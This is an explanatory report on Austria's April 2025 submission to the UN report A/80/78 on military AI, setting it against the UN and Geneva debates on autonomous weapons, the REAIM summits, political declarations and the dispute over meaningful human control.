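# Austria's 2025 submission to the UN report on military AI (A/80/78)

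## The UN's two tracks on military AI and autonomous weapons, and Austria's part in each

On 11 April 2025, Austria sent the UN Secretary-General a statement of about three pages giving its views on military AI. The UN published it with the replies of 30 other states in the annex to report A/80/78, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Most of the statement covers matters such as cyberdefence, disinformation and arms control. In a single paragraph, Austria restates its support for a treaty on autonomous weapons and explains that it says no more about them because they were not the focus of the resolution it was answering.

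By the spring of 2025, the UN General Assembly was dealing with autonomous weapons and military AI in general on separate tracks, each with its own resolutions and report. Austria had led the effort on autonomous weapons but was one of many sponsors on the military AI track.

### The terms

Military AI, which the UN calls "AI in the military domain", means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting. An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human action. UN texts often use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends options, such as possible targets, to a person who decides.

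The same target-recognition software can be used in an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. The difference is whether a person decides on the strike after the software identifies a target. If a drone circling above a road carries software that identifies a tank, and the drone fires without anyone approving the shot, it is an autonomous weapon. If the software instead marks the tank on an officer's screen and recommends a strike, and the officer decides whether to order it, the software is a decision-support system.

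The distinction can be unclear in practice, because an officer with a few seconds and no other information may approve whatever the screen shows. Several states argued in their contributions to an earlier report by the UN Secretary-General, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88, 2024), that human input is not enough if it has no material effect on how a weapon selects or engages its targets.

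States also noted in that report that they had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Some wanted to keep the word "lethal", while others, including Austria, wanted to drop it because the law protects civilians against injury as well as death. Several states would exclude certain air and missile defence systems that armed forces have used for decades. According to one view, an autonomous weapon need not use AI, so military AI and autonomous weapons overlap, but neither is simply a part of the other.

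Human control is the requirement that people understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known and most disputed form of this requirement. Some contributors to the 2024 report objected to any single standard of that kind.

A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. A political declaration is a statement of principles that states endorse without taking on such duties. Many supporters of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The weapons most often proposed for prohibition are those that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. There is still debate over which weapons belong in which tier, as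 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes.

### Autonomous weapons: from Geneva to the General Assembly

States began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose parties can add protocols on particular weapons. (Austria's submission dates the start to 2013, but it refers to UN discussions as a whole.) In 2016 the parties decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopted 11 guiding principles. In 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to report to the CCW's 2026 review conference and to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

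The CCW works by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. In Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), Andreas Bilgeri, a diplomat at Austria's mission in Geneva, called this rule a "main inhibitor" of the work. He belonged to the team behind Austria's first resolution on the subject, so he is not a neutral source. But *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024), written for the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, gives a similar account. It reports that several countries that oppose binding limits, including Russia and the United States, had blocked progress.

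Russia has defended the arrangement. Its delegate argued in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) that the expert group includes all the key states doing research in the field and strikes a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests. The argument has some merit, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and one without the main military powers would not restrict their weapons. However, the consensus rule also allows any one of those powers to block a treaty.

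No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Drafts on disarmament go first to the First Committee, where every member state can vote, and then to the full Assembly. The resulting resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but a majority can use them to commission reports, open discussions or launch negotiations. Austria began to use this route in 2022, when it delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. In 2023, Austria and states from several regions presented the draft that became resolution 78/241, the Assembly's first on autonomous weapons.

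The First Committee approved that draft with 164 votes in favour and 5 against, according to Bilgeri. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 with 152 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record. The countries that voted against it were Russia, India, Belarus and Mali, according to an AFP caption in Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023).

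Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), won a large majority partly because it made only a small request. In it, the UN General Assembly stressed the urgency of the problem, asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, and put the subject on the next year's agenda, but did not call for a treaty. The United States supported the draft in committee but told the other delegations that it opposed any parallel process and thought the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. Russia, which voted against, thought the draft was intended to move the subject out of the CCW. A vote for the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a state shared Austria's aims.

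Austria itself wanted a treaty, and on 17 April 2024 its parliament adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for one. On 29 and 30 April the foreign ministry hosted a conference in Vienna, "Humanity at the Crossroads", which drew more than 1,000 participants and delegates from 144 states. In a closing summary, the Austrian chair found "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach and recalled that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly urged states in October 2023 to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, called the situation the "Oppenheimer moment" of this generation, after the physicist who directed the building of the first atomic bomb.

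The Vienna text is a chair's summary, which commits only the chair, and it includes a statement to that effect. Far fewer states associated themselves with it than attended. The number was 20, including Austria, when the UN printed the text in A/79/88, and 32 by August 2024, according to *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General’s report* (2024), a notice by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty. The participants also disagreed on a forum. Klare reported that most of the states represented, among them Germany, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, supported negotiations on a treaty, while Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still considered the CCW the right forum.

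Austria sent the summary to the Secretary-General along with its national views, which set out in detail what a treaty should prohibit and regulate. The resulting report, A/79/88, was published on 6 August 2024 and covered the views of 73 states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024). Stop Killer Robots reviewed 58 submissions from states, groups of states and international organisations and found clear support for negotiating a binding instrument in 35. In his conclusions, Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 and suggested, as a much smaller step, that states might hold informal consultations on the report.

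The Assembly took the smaller step on 2 December 2024, adopting resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's document record lists Austria and 15 other states as sponsors of the draft. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* page names Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents and lists India, which had voted no a year earlier, among the abstainers.

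In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly decided to hold two days of open consultations in New York in 2025. All member and observer states could take part, whether or not they had joined the CCW, and so could civil society. The resolution protects the role of the expert group in Geneva in several ways. The consultations were to proceed in "full complementarity" with the group, its chair would brief participants, and the Assembly called on the group to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025. The Assembly mentioned a treaty only in the preamble, where it noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for one.

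Campaigners had hoped for more, and Stop Killer Robots blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that narrowed the draft. In *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch welcomed the new forum and argued that the record vote made it urgent to open negotiations.

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, a month after Austria submitted its views on military AI. Austria (2025) described them in its remarks as a bridge between the General Assembly and the work in Geneva. By April, when Austrian officials were finishing the submission, their campaign had produced two resolutions, a report and a date for talks in New York, but had not led to negotiations.

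### Military AI in general: resolution 79/239

The General Assembly first took up the wider subject of military AI at its 2024 session, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Until then, groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea had hosted summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023 and 2024, and the United States had issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Neither the summits nor the declaration created legal duties.

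On 16 October 2024, 22 states submitted draft L.43 to the First Committee. The draft lists its sponsors alphabetically and identifies no lead state, so Austria's place at the top does not show that it led. Both REAIM hosts sponsored the draft. Canada, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States also sponsored it, and all four had preferred to keep autonomous weapons in the CCW when they met in Vienna. Only five states, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland, were original sponsors of both this draft and the one that became resolution 79/62. Austria was therefore working on military AI with several governments that resisted its plans for a weapons treaty.

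The Assembly adopted the text, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. Its record gives the vote as 159 in favour, 2 against and 5 abstentions. In the resolution, states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, from design to decommissioning. They also encouraged help for developing countries and exchanges on the responsible use of military AI, but did not open negotiations.

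In paragraph 7, which shaped Austria's later submission, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The wording is identical in draft L.43, so Austria had endorsed this limit before writing its submission.

The phrase sets a focus but does not bar states from discussing autonomous weapons at length in their replies, and several contributors recalled their positions on them. In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledged an urgent need to address autonomous weapons, praised the work of the Geneva experts and asked that the discussion of these weapons and the broader one complement each other. Resolution 79/62 contains a matching passage on military AI.

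### How the UN compiled A/80/78

On 12 February 2025 the Office for Disarmament Affairs sent all member and observer states a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, asking for their views. It printed the replies it received by the 11 April deadline and promised to post later ones on its website. States had about two months to reply, compared with almost four for the 2024 report on autonomous weapons. Austria's reply is dated 11 April.

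Annex I contains replies from the European Union and 31 states, including China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Only 11 of the draft's 22 original sponsors have a reply in the annex, and the United States, which had sponsored the draft, is not among them. The Assembly had also invited contributions from outside government. Annex II contains those from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the International Committee of the Red Cross, twelve civil society bodies, three contributors from the scientific community, and Microsoft.

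The main part of the report, dated 5 June 2025, summarizes the governments' replies in about nine pages without attributing any opinion to a named state. It uses phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed", which sometimes indicate roughly how many states held a view but not which ones, and the summary is presented as "without prejudice" to individual positions. For instance, it records that some states preferred a legally binding framework for military AI and that others saw no present need for new legal measures. The closing section gives the Secretary-General's own conclusions. Evidence of what Austria told the UN therefore has to come from its own entry in Annex I, on pages 16 to 19.

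## What Austria told the UN about military AI

### Cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons proliferation

Austria's reply has nine short parts. Each of the first three describes a danger from AI and a defensive use of the same technology. These parts have little to do with how armed forces fight, since hackers, propagandists and would-be weapon makers can all use commercial software. Austria evidently read "the military domain" broadly enough to include security threats from civilian AI.

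Austria says that security software using AI already helps to detect intrusions into computer networks, and expects such tools to protect systems more and more automatically by searching for vulnerabilities and suspicious activity. Attackers also use AI to refine their methods and create new viruses. Austria adds that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let people without much programming skill write malware.

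Austria's description of AI as an aid to attackers has held up well, and now looks cautious. By late 2026 the strongest AI models could find and exploit software flaws with little or no human help. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to find a flaw, write a repair and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. Austria describes a race between offensive and defensive AI without mentioning this difference.

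Austria also treats AI in cyber conflict only as a tool, not as a target. The UN's summary of states' replies lists military AI's vulnerability to cyberattack and to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from. The outcome document of the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, REAIM (2026), also calls for stronger protection against such manipulation. For an army that relies on software to recognise targets, attacks on AI may be a more serious danger than attacks that use it.

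Austria calls disinformation part of "hybrid strategies", which combine military and non-military pressure. Generative AI can tailor false content to a particular place, deepfake software can imitate a person's voice or face, and networks of automated accounts can spread this material until public opinion appears to have shifted. Austria is most concerned about scale, because the number and skill of the people running a campaign no longer limit how much they can produce.

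Austria argues that specialised AI tools are the best way to expose convincing deepfakes and that using them is necessary. It offers no evidence for this, and AI looks like a weaker defence against deepfakes than against cyberattacks. A detector searches for traces that a generator leaves behind, so a better generator can make the detector obsolete. Even a detector that works may identify a fake only after many people have seen it.

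Austria warns that large language models could help malicious actors make weapons. Its examples range from blueprints and printed components for small arms to the modification of pathogens for biological warfare. If the knowledge is readily available, weapons programmes could become smaller and therefore harder for states to detect. Austria proposes using machine learning to detect anomalies, such as illicit payments or unusual patterns in satellite data. But a small group with little money and no large site leaves few such traces, so these tools would be least effective against the small programmes that most concern Austria.

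### Arms control verification and decisions in a crisis

Austria is more optimistic about arms control. AI can sort large numbers of satellite images and identify tanks, missiles, barracks and troop movements. According to Austria, violations would therefore become much harder, and the parties to an agreement "could be sure that everyone is complying".

This goes too far, even for equipment that satellites can see. Suppose software examines images of 10,000 sites, ten of which contain banned missiles. If it recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites, it will raise about 109 alarms, of which only nine are correct, and miss one violation. Inspectors would have about 109 sites to check instead of 10,000, but the software would not make anyone sure which sites contain missiles. Chile, whose reply follows Austria's in the UN report, claimed only that AI can "improve"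 verification and monitoring.

Autonomy is harder to verify because it lies in software. Two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether the program waits for a person to approve a strike. A satellite image does not show that setting, and an operator could change it with an update soon after an inspection. Inspectors would need access to the code, to tests or to records of who approved each strike. REAIM encouraged states to keep audit trails for military AI as a national measure, but did not ask them to show the records to one another.

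Austria's examples are all physical objects or activities, and Austria does not claim that AI could verify limits on autonomous weapons. But its general conclusion about arms control agreements would not hold for a treaty on those weapons.

This passage is also in some tension with the one on proliferation, where Austria warns that AI could make weapons programmes harder to detect. Here it says that AI could make illegal programmes easier to detect. Both statements can be true of different programmes, since satellite analysis should help most with those that need factories, test ranges or large stores of material.

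Austria also suggests that AI could help political and military leaders understand a tense situation better and de-escalate it. But it warns that AI could cause misunderstandings and unintended escalation, particularly because the people involved might not fully understand how a machine-learning system works. Austria does not say when one effect would outweigh the other.

Whether AI helps leaders make decisions probably depends largely on how much time they have, which Austria does not mention. The first concern listed in the United Nations summary is that AI could speed up the military decision cycle and leave people less time to decide. If leaders have hours to compare the software's assessment with other intelligence, the additional source should usually help them, but if they have only minutes, they may have to act on an assessment they cannot check. REAIM suggested that states consider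 crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the risk of unintended escalation, but Austria's reply does not include this practical step.

### Decision-support software, legal review and civilians

In its one sentence on decision-support systems, Austria says that they too need measures to ensure accountability and responsibility and to mitigate algorithmic bias, with regard to "human-machine interaction and the necessity of human agency". Algorithmic bias is a systematic error that affects some groups more than others. For example, software trained on images from one conflict might wrongly identify farmers in another region as fighters.

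Austria does not say what the measures should be. REAIM was more specific. It said that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, and that the appropriate degree of human involvement depends on factors such as the operational context, training and fatigue. Austria's phrase "human agency" is also relevant to the debate about human control, but it sets no standard for what a person must know or do before approving a recommendation.

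Austria then notes that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check that any new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful before they use it in an armed conflict. The duty begins earlier than Austria's wording might suggest. A state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon must already determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish the result.

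Austria does not mention that Article 36 binds only the parties to the protocol. More than 170 states have joined, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Some lawyers argue that every state has to review new weapons, because it could not otherwise be confident of obeying the rules that do bind it. Others dispute that states outside the treaty have this duty.

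It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A program that schedules truck repairs is clearly not a weapon or a means or method of warfare, but a program that proposes targets is harder to classify. Read narrowly, the article could treat it as a planning aid, like a map. On a wider reading, an army that relies on the program to choose its targets has adopted a new method of warfare and must review it. The wider reading seems more convincing where the software largely determines what the army attacks, because an error in it can then do the same harm as an error in a weapon's guidance system. But the treaty does not mention such software, and Austria does not connect its sentence on Article 36 with the one on decision support.

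Austria ends this part of its reply by saying that AI can help armed forces meet their obligations under international humanitarian law, especially the protection of civilians, and that projects, research and applications could serve this purpose specifically. It gives no examples. In the United Nations summary, states mention using AI to better understand where civilians are and to investigate civilian casualties.

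### The three declarations that Austria cites

Austria values multilateral discussions where states can exchange experience and best practices, and it names three texts it has endorsed. All three are political declarations and are not legally binding.

The first is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States presented at the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. Its ten measures include training for personnel, rigorous testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The endorsing states say that they "will" implement these measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but they set up no outside body to check this.

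Austria actively helped put this declaration into practice. In March 2024, delegates from 60 countries met near Washington and formed three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, and Austria led the group on oversight, at first alone. By April 2025, Austria was sharing the chair with Germany.

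The oversight group dealt with legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias. Austria raises legal review, oversight and bias within a few paragraphs of its submission. Its remark about using AI to protect civilians also resembles the second half of the declaration's measure on legal reviews, under which states should consider the same use. Austrian officials may well have drawn on the group's agenda, although these themes were common in the wider debate.

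The declaration's measure on legal reviews is broader than Article 36 but much weaker. It applies to "military AI capabilities" in general, and the declaration's description of AI includes software that generates recommendations, so the measure covers decision-support systems. However, the states that endorsed the declaration committed only to "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", and this commitment is not legally binding.

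Austria described the working group's activity as ongoing, but according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025. States can still follow the ten measures, but they no longer have the meetings and working groups that were meant to help them do so.

The second text is the Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. Sixty-one states supported it, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The ministry summarises the Blueprint's principles as compliance with international law, human responsibility and accountability, reliable and trustworthy AI, appropriate human involvement and better explainability. Fortune (2024) reported that the supporters also called for human control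 and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not support the Blueprint, mainly because of that passage, according to Just Security. Austria's own reply refers to nuclear weapons only through the general phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

The third, which Austria signed, is the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems, from the AI Action Summit of February 2025. It covers only weapon systems, while the other two cover military AI in general. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, counted 26 signatories, most of them European, compared with 60 for the summit's general statement on AI.

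Of these initiatives, REAIM is still active but has lost support. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after it was postponed from September 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Only 35 states endorsed its outcome document, Pathways to Action, compared with about 60 for each earlier summit's document, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The United States and China did not endorse it. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

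The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Austria among 45 endorsers, so at least ten states joined after the summit. The list does not show whether Austria signed at the summit or later.

Pathways to Action goes into more detail than Austria's reply, with recommendations on risk assessments, testing, audit trails and chains of command. But it only invites states and others to act on them. It also calls on the hosts of future summits to build on the work, so more are evidently expected. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over some of the training and assistance that states had organised under the US-led declaration. That would give Austria and Germany a natural place to continue their work on oversight.

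### The EU AI Act as a model

Austria next discusses the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it has to apply as a member state. It acknowledges that the act does not cover AI developed for military, defence or national security activities. This exclusion applies only to systems that serve those purposes exclusively, so a commercial program that an army also buys is still subject to the act in civilian use. Austria suggests that the act's risk-based approach "might" nevertheless be useful for the wide range of military applications.

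A risk-based approach attaches stricter rules to more dangerous uses. The AI Act bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. It requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and it sets few rules for most other systems. Armed forces could classify their software the same way, with few requirements for a program that predicts when an engine will fail and many for one that recommends targets.

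States have already accepted this idea in texts on military AI. In the Political Declaration, they reserve oversight by senior officials for "high-consequence applications". REAIM took note of an expert commission's emphasis on risk-based governance and recommended testing requirements proportionate to a system's benefits and risks.

The act's categories would be much harder to apply to military AI than its method. The EU drew them up to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in peacetime, whereas the law of war permits some intentional killing and requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. A more accurate targeting system could be dangerous and still kill fewer civilians than the method it replaces. Enforcement would also be difficult, because the act relies on public authorities that can investigate companies and take products off the market,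 and few armed forces answer to such an outside regulator. Austria's cautious wording is therefore justified, but it leaves others the difficult task of deciding which military uses belong in which category.

Austria ends by saying it is confident that the various forums will contribute to an emerging set of internationally agreed norms and standards. It does not ask for a new UN process on military AI, such as an open-ended working group, although several other states suggested one.

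### From Austria's document to the UN report

The UN's editors made small changes to the text Austria filed, most noticeably in the first sentence. Austria had quoted paragraph 7 of resolution 79/239 in full, including the request to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems. The published version only refers to the paragraph. Readers lose little, because that request appears in the report's introduction and Austria's entry still explains that autonomous weapons are outside the resolution's focus.

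The other changes correct language and form and do not alter Austria's position. The editors wrote that violations would be more difficult "to commit", gave Additional Protocol I its full title and corrected the reference number of the 2024 report on autonomous weapons, which Austria had given as UN/79/88. They also changed Austria's statement that these weapons were "not in the focus" of the resolution to "not the focus".

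Many of Austria's points also appear in the summary at the front of the report, without its name.

| Austria's point | Paragraph of the summary | How the UN attributes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can detect network intrusions and AI-generated falsehoods | 10 | "some States" for intrusions; "it was noted" for falsehoods |
| Better situational awareness can help to de-escalate crises | 12 | "Several States" |
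| AI can help to verify arms control agreements and detect illegal weapons programmes | 14 | "Several States" for verification; no attribution for illegal programmes |
| AI can help both to spread weapons of mass destruction and to curb their spread | 25 | "Several States" for the danger; "the view was also expressed" for the defence |
| States must review new weapons, and AI can support humanitarian law | 29 | "Several States" for reviews; "the view was expressed" for support |
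| States have endorsed the US-led declaration, the REAIM texts and the Paris Declaration | 41 | "Several States" |

The report's wording is sometimes very close to Austria's. Paragraph 12, for example, refers to "AI-supported situational awareness", and Austria wrote of "AI-supported improved situational awareness". But a match does not prove that Austria was the source. Chile also wrote that AI could improve arms control verification and should support non-proliferation, and it had endorsed the outcomes of both earlier REAIM summits. Where the report refers to "several States", Austria may be one of them, but it cannot be the only one.

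The summary omits two of Austria's more distinctive statements. It says that AI "could help" to monitor and verify agreements, but leaves out Austria's assurance that the parties could be certain of compliance. It also mentions existing AI legislation only in general terms, without Austria's suggestion that the AI Act's risk-based approach could guide military use.

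## How the submission treats a treaty on autonomous weapons and human control

### The paragraph on autonomous weapons

Austria's submission covers autonomous weapons in a single four-sentence paragraph, in the seventh of its nine parts. In the version the UN published, this paragraph has 221 of the submission's roughly 1,300 words, or 17 per cent, excluding headings. It is the longest paragraph in the submission, partly because UN editors added 20 words by spelling out the full title of the CCW. Nearly half of it lists UN bodies, resolutions and dates, and 14 words state Austria's support for a treaty.

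Austria begins by presenting autonomous weapons as a specific issue within the broader military use of "AI and autonomy". By mentioning autonomy separately, it avoids assuming that every autonomous weapon uses AI. It then says that these weapons raise particular legal, ethical and security concerns, but does not name any. At the UN consultations a month later, Austria said it feared that nobody might be accountable for an unlawful attack, that algorithms would reduce people to data points, and that the weapons could start an arms race and spread to armed groups and criminals.

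Austria then explains why autonomous weapons are not the focus of resolution 79/239. It says that the UN has discussed them since 2013 and that a growing majority of states want international rules and limits. This is weaker than saying that most states want a treaty, since states could also agree on rules in a political declaration. Austria "therefore" only restates its own support for a legally binding instrument and points to the work under way. It calls the General Assembly's efforts "complementary" and does not say where states should negotiate the treaty.

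Some other states wrote more about autonomous weapons in their replies to UNODA. Egypt acknowledged the resolution's focus but argued that any meaningful discussion of military AI had to address autonomous weapons, and it set out a two-tier approach. Mexico put autonomous weapons in the title of its reply and listed the kinds it wanted to ban.

Austria explains why it could leave the subject to another process, but this doesn't explain why a leading advocate of a treaty didn't use the submission to argue for one. Austria may have seen no need to repeat views that the UN had published less than a year earlier. This is an inference, but Austria refers readers to the 2024 report, and New Zealand, one of its partners on autonomous weapons, explicitly asked readers to consult its own 2024 views.

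### Human control in the rest of the reply

Austria uses the words "human control" only once, in the title of the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems, whose contents it does not describe. It also refers to "the necessity of human agency" when discussing decision-support systems, and says that the EU's AI Act emphasises "human oversight".

Austria defines neither oversight nor agency. Oversight can mean just watching a system and stepping in when something goes wrong, while agency usually requires more. In a reply that UNODA also published, AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, says people exercise agency if they understand what a system does and what its effects will be, can deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that guarantees responsibility. By that standard, an officer who approves a target without time to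 think has formal oversight but little agency.

Austria also leaves out most of its usual case for a treaty. It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", mention the two-tier approach or give a deadline for negotiations. For military AI other than autonomous weapons, it does not ask for binding rules or a new UN process. It expects "internationally agreed norms and standards", which could include a treaty but could equally be further political declarations.

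The omissions on autonomous weapons do not indicate a change of policy. A month after the submission, Austria called meaningful human control a precondition for using these weapons lawfully. At the First Committee's 2025 session, it said a legal framework "with clear red lines" was still a priority. The submission also does not request binding rules for other military AI. That omission is probably more significant, because Austria did not request such rules in its 2024 views or its May 2025 remarks either.

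### What Austria proposed in 2024

Austria was much more specific in its 2024 submission to the United Nations report A/79/88. It wanted a treaty to prohibit two groups of autonomous weapons and regulate all the others.

The first group consists of weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. Austria argued that these would violate international humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained the reasoning in its 2025 reply to UNODA. The law requires attackers to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and they can do neither without knowing what the weapon will do.

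The second group consists of weapons that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. The last two phrases come from the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that protects people in war where no treaty rule does. Austria's wording leaves the scope of this ban uncertain. It could cover every autonomous weapon that targets people, as the ICRC wants, if any selection of a human target by a machine violates dignity, or it could allow some of these weapons. In May 2025 Austria called for more detailed discussion of "the rules and limits" for autonomous weapons that target people, which suggests that it had not settled on a complete ban.

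For the remaining weapons, Austria wanted rules that ensure meaningful human control, and it described three conditions for achieving this:

1. The people using the weapon understand how it functions.
2. They adequately assess the context in which they will use it.
3. Based on the first two conditions, they limit how long it operates, where, how many times it attacks and what types of target it attacks, as far as necessary.

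Suppose an army has a drone that finds and attacks radar vehicles without further approval. Its operators would first need to know which signals the drone treats as a target, and whether it could mistake a civilian airport's radar for a military one. They would then have to check for airports nearby. If there is one 20 kilometres away, they might limit the drone to a small area well away from it, half an hour of operation and two attacks. Under this approach, a person must be able to foresee the likely results and judge them on legal and moral grounds, but does not have to approve each shot.

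Austria added duties that apply throughout a weapon's life. States would have to reassess the weapon whenever its functioning changed, including through machine learning. They would also have to ensure good data, train personnel, protect the system against cyberattacks, and prevent algorithmic bias and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An international framework would provide for regular reviews of how states implement the rules. Austria considered 2026 an appropriate target date for concluding the treaty.

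Many of these requirements would make as much sense for software that recommends targets as for a weapon that attacks them. But Austria's reply on military AI specifically requests only one, measures against algorithmic bias.

### How other states replied

The table compares Austria's reply with seven others in Annex I. It covers only what each state wrote in that reply.

| State | Treaty on autonomous weapons | Binding rules on other military AI | Wording on human control |
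|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Supports one | Does not request them | "human agency" in decision support |
| Argentina | Does not mention one | Warns against "general or premature regulations" | "significant human control" |
| China | Does not mention one | Wants governance frameworks based on broad consensus; does not say whether binding | weapons "under human control" |
| Germany | Does not mention one, but supports the expert group in Geneva | Wants wider support for political commitments | "framework of human control" |
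| Mexico | Wants urgent negotiations and supports the 2026 target | Wants regulatory frameworks; does not say whether binding | "meaningful human control" |
| Pakistan | Wants a binding protocol to the CCW | Wants negotiations on concrete measures, especially on nuclear risks; does not say whether binding | "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Sees no grounds for new restrictions or prohibitions | Considers even non-binding norms premature | Accepts human control but rejects "meaningful human control" |
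| Switzerland | Does not mention one | Would consider whether new norms or instruments are needed | "context-appropriate human control and judgment" |

A state that did not mention a treaty was not necessarily opposed to one, since the resolution had asked states to focus on other matters. Switzerland had sponsored Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and Germany was coordinating a group of states in Geneva that favour the two-tier approach. Austria was therefore more explicit about a treaty than some of its partners, though much less detailed than Mexico or Pakistan.

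Like most states that replied to UNODA, Austria did not ask for binding rules on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Among the few that wanted them, Iran preferred legally binding arrangements to political ones. El Salvador called binding instruments the ultimate goal but proposed starting with standards of responsible behaviour, because the technology was moving faster than the law.

Some differences in wording may come from translation. Argentina wrote in Spanish, where "control humano significativo" is the usual equivalent of "meaningful human control". Russia and Mexico, however, clearly differ on policy.

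### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

In paragraph 34 of the summary, UNODA reports that many states stressed human control, but others thought concepts such as "meaningful human control" were not defined well enough. According to one view, this concept could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military AI.

The summary does not name the critics, but several states made objections of this kind in their replies. Russia wrote that the phrase and similar ones generally have no legal bearing and only politicise the discussion. Indonesia, which uses the phrase itself, said states still needed to agree on what "meaningful" entails in practice. The Netherlands preferred the term "context-appropriate" judgement and control, and argued that more human control does not always make the use of AI more responsible. For instance, a ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile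 before anyone could approve the shot.

Austria answers the charge of vagueness by spelling out what control requires. In May 2025 it acknowledged that states had very different notions of control, and said it was necessary to specify how they should achieve it. Its three conditions from 2024 are an attempt to do this. They also partly meet the Dutch objection, because the limits on a weapon depend on what it is and where an army uses it.

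Some of the conditions are still vague. Austria does not say how well an operator must understand a weapon, or when an assessment of the context is "adequate". But the law of war already relies on terms like these. For example, it requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions, and commanders and courts work out what that means in each case. Vagueness is a reason to negotiate the details carefully rather than to reject the concept.

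In its reply to UNODA, Russia suggests that states can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, operating time, area and scale of use, which is almost the same list as Austria's third condition. But Russia would let each state choose its own forms of control, while Austria wants a treaty to make control an obligation. A better definition would not resolve that disagreement, so the definition is not the main obstacle to agreement.

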